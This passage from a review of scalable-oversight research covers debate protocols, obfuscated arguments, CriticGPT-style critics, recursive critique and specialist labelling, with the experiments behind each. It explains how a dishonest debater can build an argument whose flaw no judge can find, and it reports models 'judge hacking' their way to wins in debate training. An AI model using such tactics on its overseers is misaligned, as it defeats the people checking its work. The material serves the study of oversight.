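A longer context helps the human judge much less. Wu and colleagues could trace a doubtful claim down the tree of summaries to a passage, but a summary written in one go has no such tree, so the judge must search the book or read it. In *FABLES* (2024), people checked summaries of whole books, which cost $200 to $250 and took ten hours of work per book, not counting reading time. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the view that human evaluations of long summaries aren't reproducible at all, and adds that a long book has many valid summaries.

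People can agree on narrower questions. For *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of Chinese and English fiction, two annotators checked 204 summaries for errors, with an agreement of 0.902. But they saw each faulty summary next to a sound one, which made the errors easier to find. Someone supervising a model would not usually have a sound summary for comparison.

Models could do the checking instead, but most of those tested on *LongNovel* became less accurate with longer texts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 75.5% on texts of about 16,000 tokens to 67% on texts of about 100,000. Guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-v4-flash did slightly better on the longer texts, at 83%. The scores for the longest texts are uncertain by eight or nine points either way because they are based on only 100 summaries.

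*LongNovel* also tested checking summaries in small pieces. A program cut each summary into blocks of 75 Chinese characters, matched each block with part of the novel, and accepted the summary only if the model accepted every block. On the longest texts, this lowered DeepSeek-v3's accuracy from 67% to 50%, while GPT-5.2's barely changed, from 74% to 75%. Small errors compound, as in any long chain of steps, because a 1,500-character summary has 20 blocks and one wrong rejection fails the whole summary.

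Someone who hasn't read the book may also find the remaining errors harder to notice than those of 2021. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to rank human summaries against those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources were Chinese novels, news, science articles, recorded talks and EU laws. The human summary ranked above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. Across all sources, human summaries scored on average 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT and Claude for coherence.

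Anyone can judge a summary's coherence just by reading it, but judging its faithfulness and informativeness requires knowledge of the source. In 2021, a judge who hadn't read *In an Instant* could see that something was wrong when a dead character turned up at a wedding. But the same judge couldn't tell from a fluent summary that it left out Clara's lie.

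## Programs and physics arguments split into small pieces

A novel comes in chapters, so a program could cut it into passages without understanding the story. A mathematical puzzle or a question about forces has no such breaks, so someone has to work out where to divide it. In two experiments, neither involving a language model, people tried to do this and mostly failed. In one, programmers passed a puzzle along a chain, with ten minutes each. In the other, people who knew physics argued in front of judges who knew little physics.

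### Relay programming

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking tasks, ran the programming experiment from September to November 2018. It wanted to know whether people can solve hard problems by breaking them into self-contained parts, each of which someone could solve without knowing the whole problem.

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and a working program. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player, who had seen none of this work, then took over both for ten minutes. This continued until someone's program produced the answer the website accepted. Ought estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per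 puzzle.

The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 puzzles and solving four. Even at 90 minutes per puzzle, people working alone would have solved 32 in that time. This comparison is a little unfair to the relay, because the 90 minutes is an estimate and the players left useful partial work on some of the other puzzles. On one, the best answer was wrong by only 0.00000001. Puzzles also received an average of only about seven turns, or 72 minutes, which might not have been enough for a single programmer either.

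In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total on one puzzle, so a lack of total time doesn't explain the failure. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code set a value to false that should have been true, and the error was still there when the last player finished. Most of them could probably have corrected the line if someone had pointed to it. But to find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, and each player's ten minutes was hardly enough to read them.

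One participant described opening a ten-page document and needing the whole turn to read it. This participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step. For example, one puzzle needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing its purpose. Ought had hoped to see this kind of decomposition, but someone first had to understand the puzzle well enough to see that it needed the test.

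Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient on these puzzles than one person, and thought that players might learn to divide the work better with practice. It wrote "probably" because it had not compared the two rigorously. The project's leader later called the experiment not particularly informative, since the choice of puzzles, the mix of players or the software could each have caused the poor result. In 2019 Ought moved on to software that arranged subtasks in a tree and showed each person only one of them. Relay players had to catch up on the entire problem at every turn, which a good tree would make unnecessary.

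Wentworth, who sees sandwiching as a form of problem factorisation, heard a harsher account from a participant, who said that people kept repeating each other's work until one player, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. The account is second-hand, but someone had predicted much the same before the first game. They thought that the fifth player on a 45-minute puzzle might well work out the answer alone, and that a harder puzzle would take more than 50 times as long by relay. They would have been considerably more optimistic if each player had 30 minutes.

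### Whether problems split in general

In 2022 Wentworth argued that anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people should have expected the relay to fail. He was criticizing a scheme he called an infinite bureaucracy, in which a person with little time delegates subproblems to assistants, who delegate parts of those to further assistants, without limit. Researchers had hoped to build such a hierarchy from AI models that imitate people.

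In his view, bureaucracies fail because coordination is scarce, not because the people in them are selfish or lazy. Most are decent and want to help, but someone has to know enough about every part to define it properly and to notice when the parts no longer fit together. He also described a problem specific to very large hierarchies, where some assistants far down the tree may send up a message that is persuasive but wrong. People at each level pass on what convinces them, so the messages that reach the top have been repeatedly selected for persuasiveness, even if everyone involved is honest.

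Some who replied pointed to the success of large companies. One observed that among start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator, value at sale rises roughly in line with the number of employees. Wentworth answered that successful companies hire more people because they are already valuable, citing Instagram, which he recalled had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. A hundred people can do more in a month than one person, but the scheme works only if they can still do so when nobody is allowed to understand or carry out a large share of the work.

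A commenter with experience of engineering teams doubted that such work can be split into small pieces. They argued that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with largely overlapping knowledge. Changing an algorithm may be the easiest way to solve a problem with a laser, but somebody has to know about both to see this. The commenter expected the project to collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

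Other replies questioned whether human organisations are a good guide to AI. In economic theory, much of the inefficiency of organisations comes from people's conflicting interests, which copies of one person or model would not have. Wentworth replied that the start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked had no serious conflict but still had plenty of coordination problems. He was more receptive to the point that developers could design one elaborate procedure and reuse it for every copy of a model, whereas a human organisation has to train each employee. But he thought that if the scheme depended on this advantage, researchers should prioritise testing such procedures on people.

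Wentworth agreed that some problems split well. Production lines divide manufacturing into small tasks, and competitive markets in interchangeable products divide production between firms that know little about each other. He was also much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he objected that a general strategy for making AI safe would have to split a great many subproblems, and a single subproblem that nobody can split without missing something crucial could ruin the result.

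The more flexible the plan, the weaker this last step is, because people who notice that a subproblem won't split can give it to one expert for a month. The dangerous case is a split that looks fine but leaves something out, like the lie about Lisbon in the imagined mystery novel. Wentworth's evidence also mostly concerns finding solutions, whereas a supervisor only has to judge them. The relay players had to invent an approach, write the program and correct it. Ten-minute reviewers might do much better with a finished program and a written explanation of each function, which the relay did not test.

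### Physics debates and the flaw nobody could find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people divided up the checking of an answer. Two human debaters defended opposing answers to a physics question, such as one about an iceberg, a train on a circular track or a ball on a string. To show that they reasoned well but knew little physics, judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

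In each round, a debater supported an answer with several smaller claims that together were supposed to imply it. The debaters then chose one of these claims to dispute and broke it down in the same way, until they reached a claim the judge could decide. Whoever won that last claim won the debate. The judge therefore saw only one path through the argument, and the method relied on the honest debater to guide the dispute towards the flaw.

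Dishonest debaters found several ways around the early rules, and the researchers closed them one at a time. For instance, some debaters made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The researchers then let the opponent cross-examine that debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the vague statement, and a contradiction between the two exposed the trick. But the researchers found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a wrong answer in which both debaters know there must be an error but neither knows where it is.

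Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is a product of smaller numbers, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these steps must be false. No known method lets the honest debater reliably tell which in a reasonable time, because repeating that method on ever smaller ranges would reveal a factor.

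A judge might not be fooled by this example, because searching for factors is obviously harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano worried more about the physics arguments, which looked like honest ones. Their general recipe for producing such arguments has an exact version in formal logic.

Suppose that F is false and a debater wants to defend it. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as anyone in the debate can tell, and makes two claims:

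1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, claim 2 is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 counts as true under the rules of logic. So exactly one of the two is false, and nobody knows which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement, which gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

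The honest debater can say that F is false, so one of the 128 claims must be wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one person who trusts it and another who insists it contains a mistake somewhere.

### Why sound steps don't add up to a sound argument

Small chances of error compound over a long argument. If an argument has 100 necessary steps, each independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. Even if the judge's 99% estimates are accurate, the judge should still bet against the conclusion.

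Honest arguments in the physics debates had the same weakness. Barnes and Christiano partly worked out two of them, and less than half of each argument already contained around 30 claims. When the debaters reached claims that a judge could decide, their largest disagreement was over whether a claim was 96% or almost 100% certain. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

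Spot checks hardly help a judge tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and is equally likely to be sound or to contain one wrong step. If the judge checks five steps at random and finds no error, the chance that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 51%, because 95% of the obfuscated arguments would also pass. After 50 clean checks it is 67%. In the debates about a hidden story, a skilled opponent's failure to refute a claim made it more credible, because the opponent could search the text. Here the same failure is almost no evidence, because an expert is no better than the judge at guessing where the flaw lies.

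Random checks work better if the conclusion doesn't depend on every step. If a conclusion holds unless more than half of 100 pieces of evidence are mistaken, five random checks of a false argument would miss all the mistakes less than about 3% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust arguments that are either small enough to search or robust enough to tolerate errors. They believe many important decisions rest on neither kind.

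An honest expert may also be unable to justify an intuition. A reader asked why the honest debater couldn't just argue that the other side's reasoning looked suspicious. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and sensing that a certain approach makes things messy. The debaters knew things the judges didn't, so the judges could learn from them, but only what the debaters could put into words.

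The researchers observed this debating tactic but did not measure how often it fools judges. As far as they could tell, someone could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied, but they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. The problem still lowered their expectations for debate. The earlier PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano now expected to reach only the class MA, which contains questions whose answer has a proof short enough to write out and check in full, with some allowance for random error.

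### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader had suggested that each debater write down a complete argument at the start, so that the opponent could quote the faulty passage. The researchers agreed that this works for arguments short enough to write down, and said they would run debates in a similar way in practice. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turned this kind of debate into a formal protocol with proofs.

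They describe a task as a procedure in ordinary language, with some steps that require human judgement. Their main example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The model has to find studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires human judgement. As in the step-by-step protocol described earlier, one debater writes down every step, the other identifies one as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step.

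Obfuscation fails here because every step is written out. With 100 steps, the opponent checks all 100 and is certain to find the flaw, while the judge still has to check only one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for a procedure of T steps, the honest debater always wins with an effort of order T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T becomes. The protocol is named for keeping the work reasonable for both the honest debater and the judge.

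People don't always agree on whether a study is flawed, so a second version of the protocol lets the debater state a probability. For example, the debater might leave out a study and say that 75% of people would call it flawed. If the opponent objects, the organisers ask a sample of raters, and the debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long procedure, so this version also assumes that the procedure is K-Lipschitz. This means that if no single judgement's probability shifts by more than δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K². In a chain where every step is necessary, K can be about as large as the number of steps, and the protocol saves no human effort. The protocol works best where the result depends little on any single judgement.

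The published protocol is far from practical. It needs a constant number of human judgements, but that number can be large. With K = 1, the formula requires the judge to sample the disputed step nearly 20 million times. The constants were chosen to make the proof work and are surely far from the best possible, and a version that the researchers checked by computer uses different ones.

Three assumptions limit the result:

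- A complete record that a person could check must exist, and the model must be able to write it. If a system knows something only as a pattern learned from data, there may be no such record.
- The debaters must predict human judgements very accurately.
- The judgement on the disputed step must be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some kinds of step.

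Even a record that exists in principle may be too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation that is short in a form an AI can judge can become impossibly long when put in a form a person can judge. If the length of the human version were the cube of the AI version's, 1,000 steps would become a billion. This pushes designers back towards debates that explore only one path through an argument, and obfuscation arises in those debates.

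*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) does without the second debater. Existing methods let a single untrusted system prove its result to a much weaker checker, and the paper extends them to procedures that consult an outside source such as human judgement. It lists obfuscated arguments among the known limitations of debate.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the single path but changes the second debater's task. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, as before. The estimator now states how likely the various combinations of true and false subclaims are, and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until the last round, when human judgement decides the outcome. The prover's reward grows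 with the size of the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the direction of the error correctly.

In the 100-step example, exactly one step is wrong, and the estimator can treat each step as equally likely to be the one. It then gives each step a 99% chance of being right and the whole argument a 0% chance. The earlier figure of 37% assumed that errors are independent, but the estimator is free to describe them as linked. The prover now has to show that one of these probabilities is mistaken. It doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it will most likely pick a correct step, for which 99% is off by one percentage point. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error there is about a hundredth of a point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

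The difficulty shifts to honest provers, because an estimator can also express doubt about correct arguments. To win, an honest prover must be able to answer every subquestion that comes up, and the argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. The claim is overturned only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If each has a probability ε of being wrong, the worst case is that they fall into four equal groups, where the studies in a group are all wrong together and no two groups are wrong at once. The claim then fails with probability 4ε, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, the worst case is that no two steps fail at once.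 The chain then fails with probability 10ε, so ρ is 10.

If both conditions hold, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of rounds. A prover that answers correctly only a fraction of the time gets, on average, about that fraction of the reward if it faces a good enough estimator. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but only by a limited factor. Training that rewards the prover for winning should therefore teach it to answer correctly. This result holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still get individual debates wrong.

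The number of debates needed before the reward is useful for training also depends on stability, and grows as ρᵈ. With two rounds of ten subclaims, that is on the order of 16 debates when ρ is 4 and 100 when ρ is 10. The argument has only 100 parts at the bottom level, so for a fragile chain the protocol saves no work over checking them all. The number of subclaims per round also has to stay small, because the bound on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten.

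The protocol rejects an unstable argument even when it is correct and both debaters know it. The designers accept this error as the safer one, because the protocol can't distinguish an unstable true argument from an obfuscated false one. Mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, and the designers suggest that a computer could check them, with debate used for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Similarly, a code reviewer who can't find a bug may still ask for enough overlapping tests that a few unreliable ones wouldn't matter.

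An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the theory's main theorem false, and the July 2026 version corrects the error. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and ordinary training might not find such an estimator.

That version still lists experiments with language models as an open question. It recommends giving the two debaters different roles, asking for explicit probabilities and updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. A July 2026 research update on training models through debate games, which links to Barnes and Christiano, reports both more accurate proposals and judge hacking, in which models win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. A participant in the discussion of prover-estimator debate argued for experiments with well-trained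 human judges who engage deeply with each question. The standard should be whether the judges reach the right answer with very high reliability, since they can improve significantly on a baseline and still be wrong too often to rely on.

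## Critiques that point to one flaw at a time

In the physics debates, an expert could be sure that an argument contained a mistake and still be unable to find it. When a model can find the mistake, the judge's task becomes much easier. A critique points to one flaw, so the judge only has to decide whether that flaw is real, not whether the whole answer is good.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to review code. In one example, a program should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checks whether a file's location begins with those characters. A reader might miss the flaw, which the model's critique identifies: a folder with a similar name would also pass. Anyone who can read the line containing the check can confirm this by imagining a folder called "/safedir2", without understanding the rest of the program.

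Critiquing one flaw at a time is a form of decomposition in which the critic searches the answer and the judge checks only the spot the critic points to. It doesn't require anyone to combine the parts afterwards, as the book summaries do, or to defend an opposing answer, as debate does.

### What the judge learns from a critique

One confirmed flaw shows that an answer is wrong, however good the rest of it is. Rejecting ten critiques of a program, though, doesn't prove the program correct, because it may have another flaw that the critic missed. As with a debater who fails to refute a claim, the critic's failure is good evidence that the program is correct only if the critic would probably have found a flaw had there been one.

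The same asymmetry puts sound answers at risk, because a judge who accepts even one false critique will reject the answer. Suppose a judge accepts a false critique 5% of the time, and a critic makes eight of them against a sound answer. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A longer list of critiques therefore helps the judge catch more bad answers, but it also leads the judge to reject more sound ones.

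### Flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models on human examples to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One summary gave the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the story is set in a video game, which a reader can confirm from its last words, "Minecraft Steve".

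Paid raters listed as many flaws as they could find in each summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt or edit. The assisted raters found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. For summaries the model had written itself, assistance raised the share in which raters found a flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

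The researchers checked whether assisted raters found more flaws only because they accepted bad critiques. They included summaries that people had written to be misleading, usually with one hidden flaw that the writer had described in advance. Unassisted raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and assisted raters found it 45% of the time. The writers considered 73% of the unassisted raters' critiques valid and 71% of the assisted raters', so the extra critiques were about as good as the others.

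Even so, assisted raters missed more than half of the hidden flaws. If half of all summaries had such a flaw and raters never accepted a false critique, a summary in which an assisted rater found no flaw would have a 65% chance of being sound, compared with 58% for an unassisted rater.

The experiment only loosely fit the sandwiching setup, because the raters could read the text themselves and people wrote more helpful critiques than the model did. The model still helped by pointing out flaws that an individual rater had overlooked.

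### Flaws a model detects but doesn't describe

A model can help a judge in this way only if it can put the flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to detect flaws with its ability to describe them. They had the model write two answers to a question, then chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged which critique had found the more serious flaw.

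On summaries, the model's estimates led to better choices than its critiques did, and larger models did not narrow the gap. The same was true for a logic puzzle in which a critique had to name one condition the answer failed to meet. For addition and reading comprehension, the critiques led to better choices, possibly because an independent check had removed invalid critiques.

Saunders and colleagues conclude that models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express as critiques. A judge who depends on critiques would not learn of flaws that the model leaves out. They also suggest that a model might judge summaries partly by their writing style, in which case it may have no particular flaw to describe.

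A model can also describe flaws that a yes-or-no test misses. McAleese and colleagues trained detectors to judge whether someone had put a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, models that write critiques still found the bug about 54% of the time.

### Inserted and natural bugs in code

To train their critic, CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers described each bug and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew of at least one real bug, they could check whether a critique had found it. Raters agreed less with each other when they compared critiques without a known bug to check for.

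The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones that ChatGPT had produced. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find, but they differed from the mistakes models usually make. The natural set included only bugs that an earlier rater had caught. Neither set therefore represents the natural bugs that people miss, which matter most for oversight.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how short the human reviews were, but also say that reviewers didn't know some code libraries well and that some bugs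 were difficult.

A further test used answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly unrelated to code, that one rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but it shows that one rater's failure to find a flaw can be weak evidence that an answer has none.

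### Working with the critic

In another condition, reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews covered the serious problems about as fully as CriticGPT's reviews did, and more fully than reviews by people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than reviews by people working alone.

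This is direct evidence of complementary errors, since people tended to miss real bugs and CriticGPT more often reported bugs that didn't exist. If we treat each possible bug as one item, the real bugs that only CriticGPT noticed are part of the risk, and the invented bugs that people rejected are part of the opportunity. If the reviewers had deleted comments at random, they would have lost real bugs along with invented ones, making their reviews less complete.

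When the researchers shortened CriticGPT's reviews, the reviews included fewer invented bugs but also missed more real ones. Reviewers working with CriticGPT combined completeness and accuracy better than CriticGPT alone did at any length tested.

However, people from the same pool of programmers judged which reported bugs were invented. An invented bug that convinced the reviewer could also have convinced the rater, so the improvement in accuracy may be smaller than it appears. Raters preferred the assisted reviews to unassisted ones 60% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's own reviews.

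### Critiques that the judge cannot settle

One of the programs in the paper by McAleese and colleagues encrypts a message. CriticGPT criticized the program for discarding an authentication tag, which would reveal whether someone had altered the message, and for loading the encryption library under a name that could be confused with an older, insecure library. The researchers report that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on this program is an invented bug, but they don't say which. A judge who knows Python but not cryptography can see that the program does both things, but can't tell whether either is a flaw, even when the critique points to the exact line.

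Saunders and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with summaries, where a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. A critique can also raise a harder question than the original. For example, an objection to a climate policy may depend on the policy's economic effects, which may depend on how the climate will change.

In a study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a system's answers after searching online, even when the answers were wrong. In their other study, seeing arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but none of the methods they tested had an overall advantage.

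Critiques may also fail to help people choose between answers. McAleese and colleagues gave programmers 20 minutes to choose between a correct and a faulty solution to a difficult coding problem, without running the code. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices, apparently because the critic couldn't find the bugs either. In an early trial by Saunders and colleagues, human-written critiques significantly helped raters compare answers, but the benefit of model-written critiques was small enough to be due to chance.

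CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted piece of code. This format doesn't fit some complex bugs, which arise from the way many lines work together. McAleese and colleagues did not test such bugs.

### Automated reviewers since 2025

By late 2025, a model was reviewing every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive, and that the reviewer worked much better when it could consult the whole codebase instead of only the changed lines. According to a second-hand account, ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. These figures measure whether developers accepted the reviews, not whether the reviews were correct.

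ZenML adds that OpenAI designed the reviewer to avoid false alarms even if this meant missing some bugs. This makes each comment more believable, but a lack of comments becomes weaker evidence that the code is sound. Developers who take a lack of comments as approval would be relying on the reviewer where it is least informative, and Trębacz lists over-reliance among the new risks.

The Louisiana State University article *Can AI Spot Problems with Apps’ User Interface Design Better than Users?* (2026) describes a similar tool for app screens. Fifteen professional developers agreed that about 82% of the problems it reported were real, and the tool found more problems than they did. Many of the problems it reported were ones a developer can check directly, such as buttons that are too small or text that is too faint.

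Models are less reliable at judging research plans. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of machine-learning proposals that differed only by one planted flaw, and often failed to choose the sound one. They favoured proposals that were specific and looked conventional, even when the flaw was in those specifics. Real reviewing is harder, because the reviewer has no sound version of the proposal to compare with the flawed one.

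### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, someone can criticise the critique. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a hierarchy in complexity theory, in which each added level lets a judge of fixed ability settle a larger class of problems. The comparison assumes the judge can recognise a valid critique at the last level.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging becomes easier at each higher level. Their 32 participants, all graduates, worked on multiple-choice exam questions. At the lowest level, a person answered a question and explained why. At the next level, another person compared two such answers and gave their own, with reasons. A person at the level above also saw two of these comparisons, and so on. Everyone answered the original question and could reject all the earlier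 answers.

When people did all the work, accuracy rose with each level in all five subjects. In mathematics, it went from 66% to 83% to 91%. But a critique of critiques takes about five times as much labour as a single answer. Critiques of critiques were only zero to four percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among ordinary critiques that took the same total labour, a gain of fewer than three of the 64 questions in each subject.

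Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers and critiques from two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, on harder questions where the model did better than the participants. The table shows people's accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the accuracy of the AI outputs they judged.

| Subject and model size | Person alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
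|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 44 | 53 (46) | 56 (48) | 55 (51) |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 44 | 69 (63) | 70 (62) | 66 (64) |
| English, 7 billion | 34 | 59 (52) | 67 (62) | 64 (65) |
| English, 72 billion | 34 | 67 (66) | 64 (66) | 72 (68) |

Most of the improvement came when people first saw the AI's answers, and they could have achieved much of it by copying those answers. Judging critiques instead of answers raised accuracy in three of the four rows, but moving to the next level lowered it in three. With 64 questions, chance could easily shift each score by six points, so the data don't show that judging keeps getting easier. More encouragingly, people were more accurate than the outputs they judged in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and by about four points on average across all 12.

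People could also find the task easier without doing it better. On the English questions with the smaller model, participants were fastest and most confident when they judged critiques of critiques, but slightly less accurate than when they judged critiques. The experiment left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so it doesn't show whether people can correct a model that makes the same mistake every time.

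*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) applies the idea to scientific reviewing. In its small feasibility study, four people rate ChatGPT 5.1's comments on a manuscript, and the model examines comments by human reviewers.

A model's higher-level critiques add little if they repeat its earlier mistakes. Wen and colleagues also tested small models without human judges, on questions the models often got wrong. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave the correct answer 55.5% of the time when it compared a correct answer with a wrong one, but only 1.1% of the time when both answers were wrong.

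## Specialists who can only rule answers out

Judging the critique of the encryption program required knowledge of one field, cryptography. Other questions draw on so many fields that no single judge could settle them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes dividing the judging of such questions among specialists.

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still know that the illness isn't cardiovascular, which rules out "cardiovascular disease" if it is one of the options. Machine-learning researchers call such a judgement a complementary label, which marks an option as wrong without identifying the right one. They have studied these labels since 2017, mainly because the labels cost less than ordinary ones.

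A complementary label rules out an answer, but it need not provide complementary information, meaning information that one party has and the other lacks. The cardiologist's judgement is a complementary label even if the model had already classified the heart as healthy.

The method splits the task by the judges' fields. Each specialist sees the whole question but decides only whether the answer lies in their own field. Nobody has to combine these judgements into an answer, because the aim is to measure how often the model is right. In the book-summary work, by contrast, each rater saw one piece of the text, and the model then had to combine the pieces.

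### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Suppose each question has K options and each option belongs to a different specialist. For each question, the organisers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer is that specialist's option. A yes gives an ordinary label, which confirms the right answer, and a no gives a complementary label, which rules out one option. Because the organisers choose whom to ask at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

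Let A be the model's accuracy, and consider the questions with a ruled-out option. When the model is right, it never picks that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the one the specialist ruled out is 1/(K − 1). The share s of questions on which the model picks the ruled-out option is therefore, on average:

s = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives:

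A = 1 − (K − 1)s

With four options and a share of 10%, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. It doesn't matter which wrong options the model tends to choose, because the draw is random.

Yin and colleagues use the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option. If this share is q, their estimator is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). In the example, q is 90%, so the estimate is 3 × 0.90 − 2, which is again 70%. Replacing q with 1 − s turns their formula into the one above.

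The method provides little information about any single answer. If a specialist rules out an option that the model didn't choose, the chance that the model is right rises only from 70% to 78% (0.70/0.90).

### The cost in precision

A ruled-out option carries less information than a confirmed answer, so the estimate varies more from sample to sample. With n labels, the variances are:

Confirmed answers: A(1 − A)/n

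Ruled-out options: (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n

Matching the precision of one confirmed answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out options, where K is the number of answer options per question and A is the model's accuracy. That is about four when there are 4 options and the model is right 70% of the time, but 71 when there are 16 options and the model is right 20% of the time.

A random specialist says yes to about one question in K, so the organisers end up with both kinds of label. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates in a weighted average:

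A_mix = w × A_confirmed + (1 − w) × A_ruled-out

The weight w is the variance of the ruled-out estimate divided by the sum of the two variances, so the more precise estimate gets more weight. Since the variances depend on the unknown A, the organisers calculate them from the estimates. A second version, based on maximum likelihood, gives almost the same results.

With 400 questions, four options and a true accuracy of 70%, the typical errors are:

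| Labels used | Number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed answers | 100 | 4.6 points |
| Ruled-out options | 300 | 5.2 points |
| Both, with w = 0.56 | 400 | 3.4 points |

If specialists are as reliable as the method assumes, the organisers could also ask them in turn until the answer is clear. With four options this takes at most three judgements, since three rejections leave one option, and 2.25 on average. The same 400 judgements would settle about 178 questions, again with a standard error of 3.4 points. Asking one random specialist per question is more efficient only when the model is right more than 70% of the time.

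This alternative also shows that the method assumes the panel as a whole can answer every question, even though no single specialist can. The method can't handle a question that the whole panel couldn't answer.

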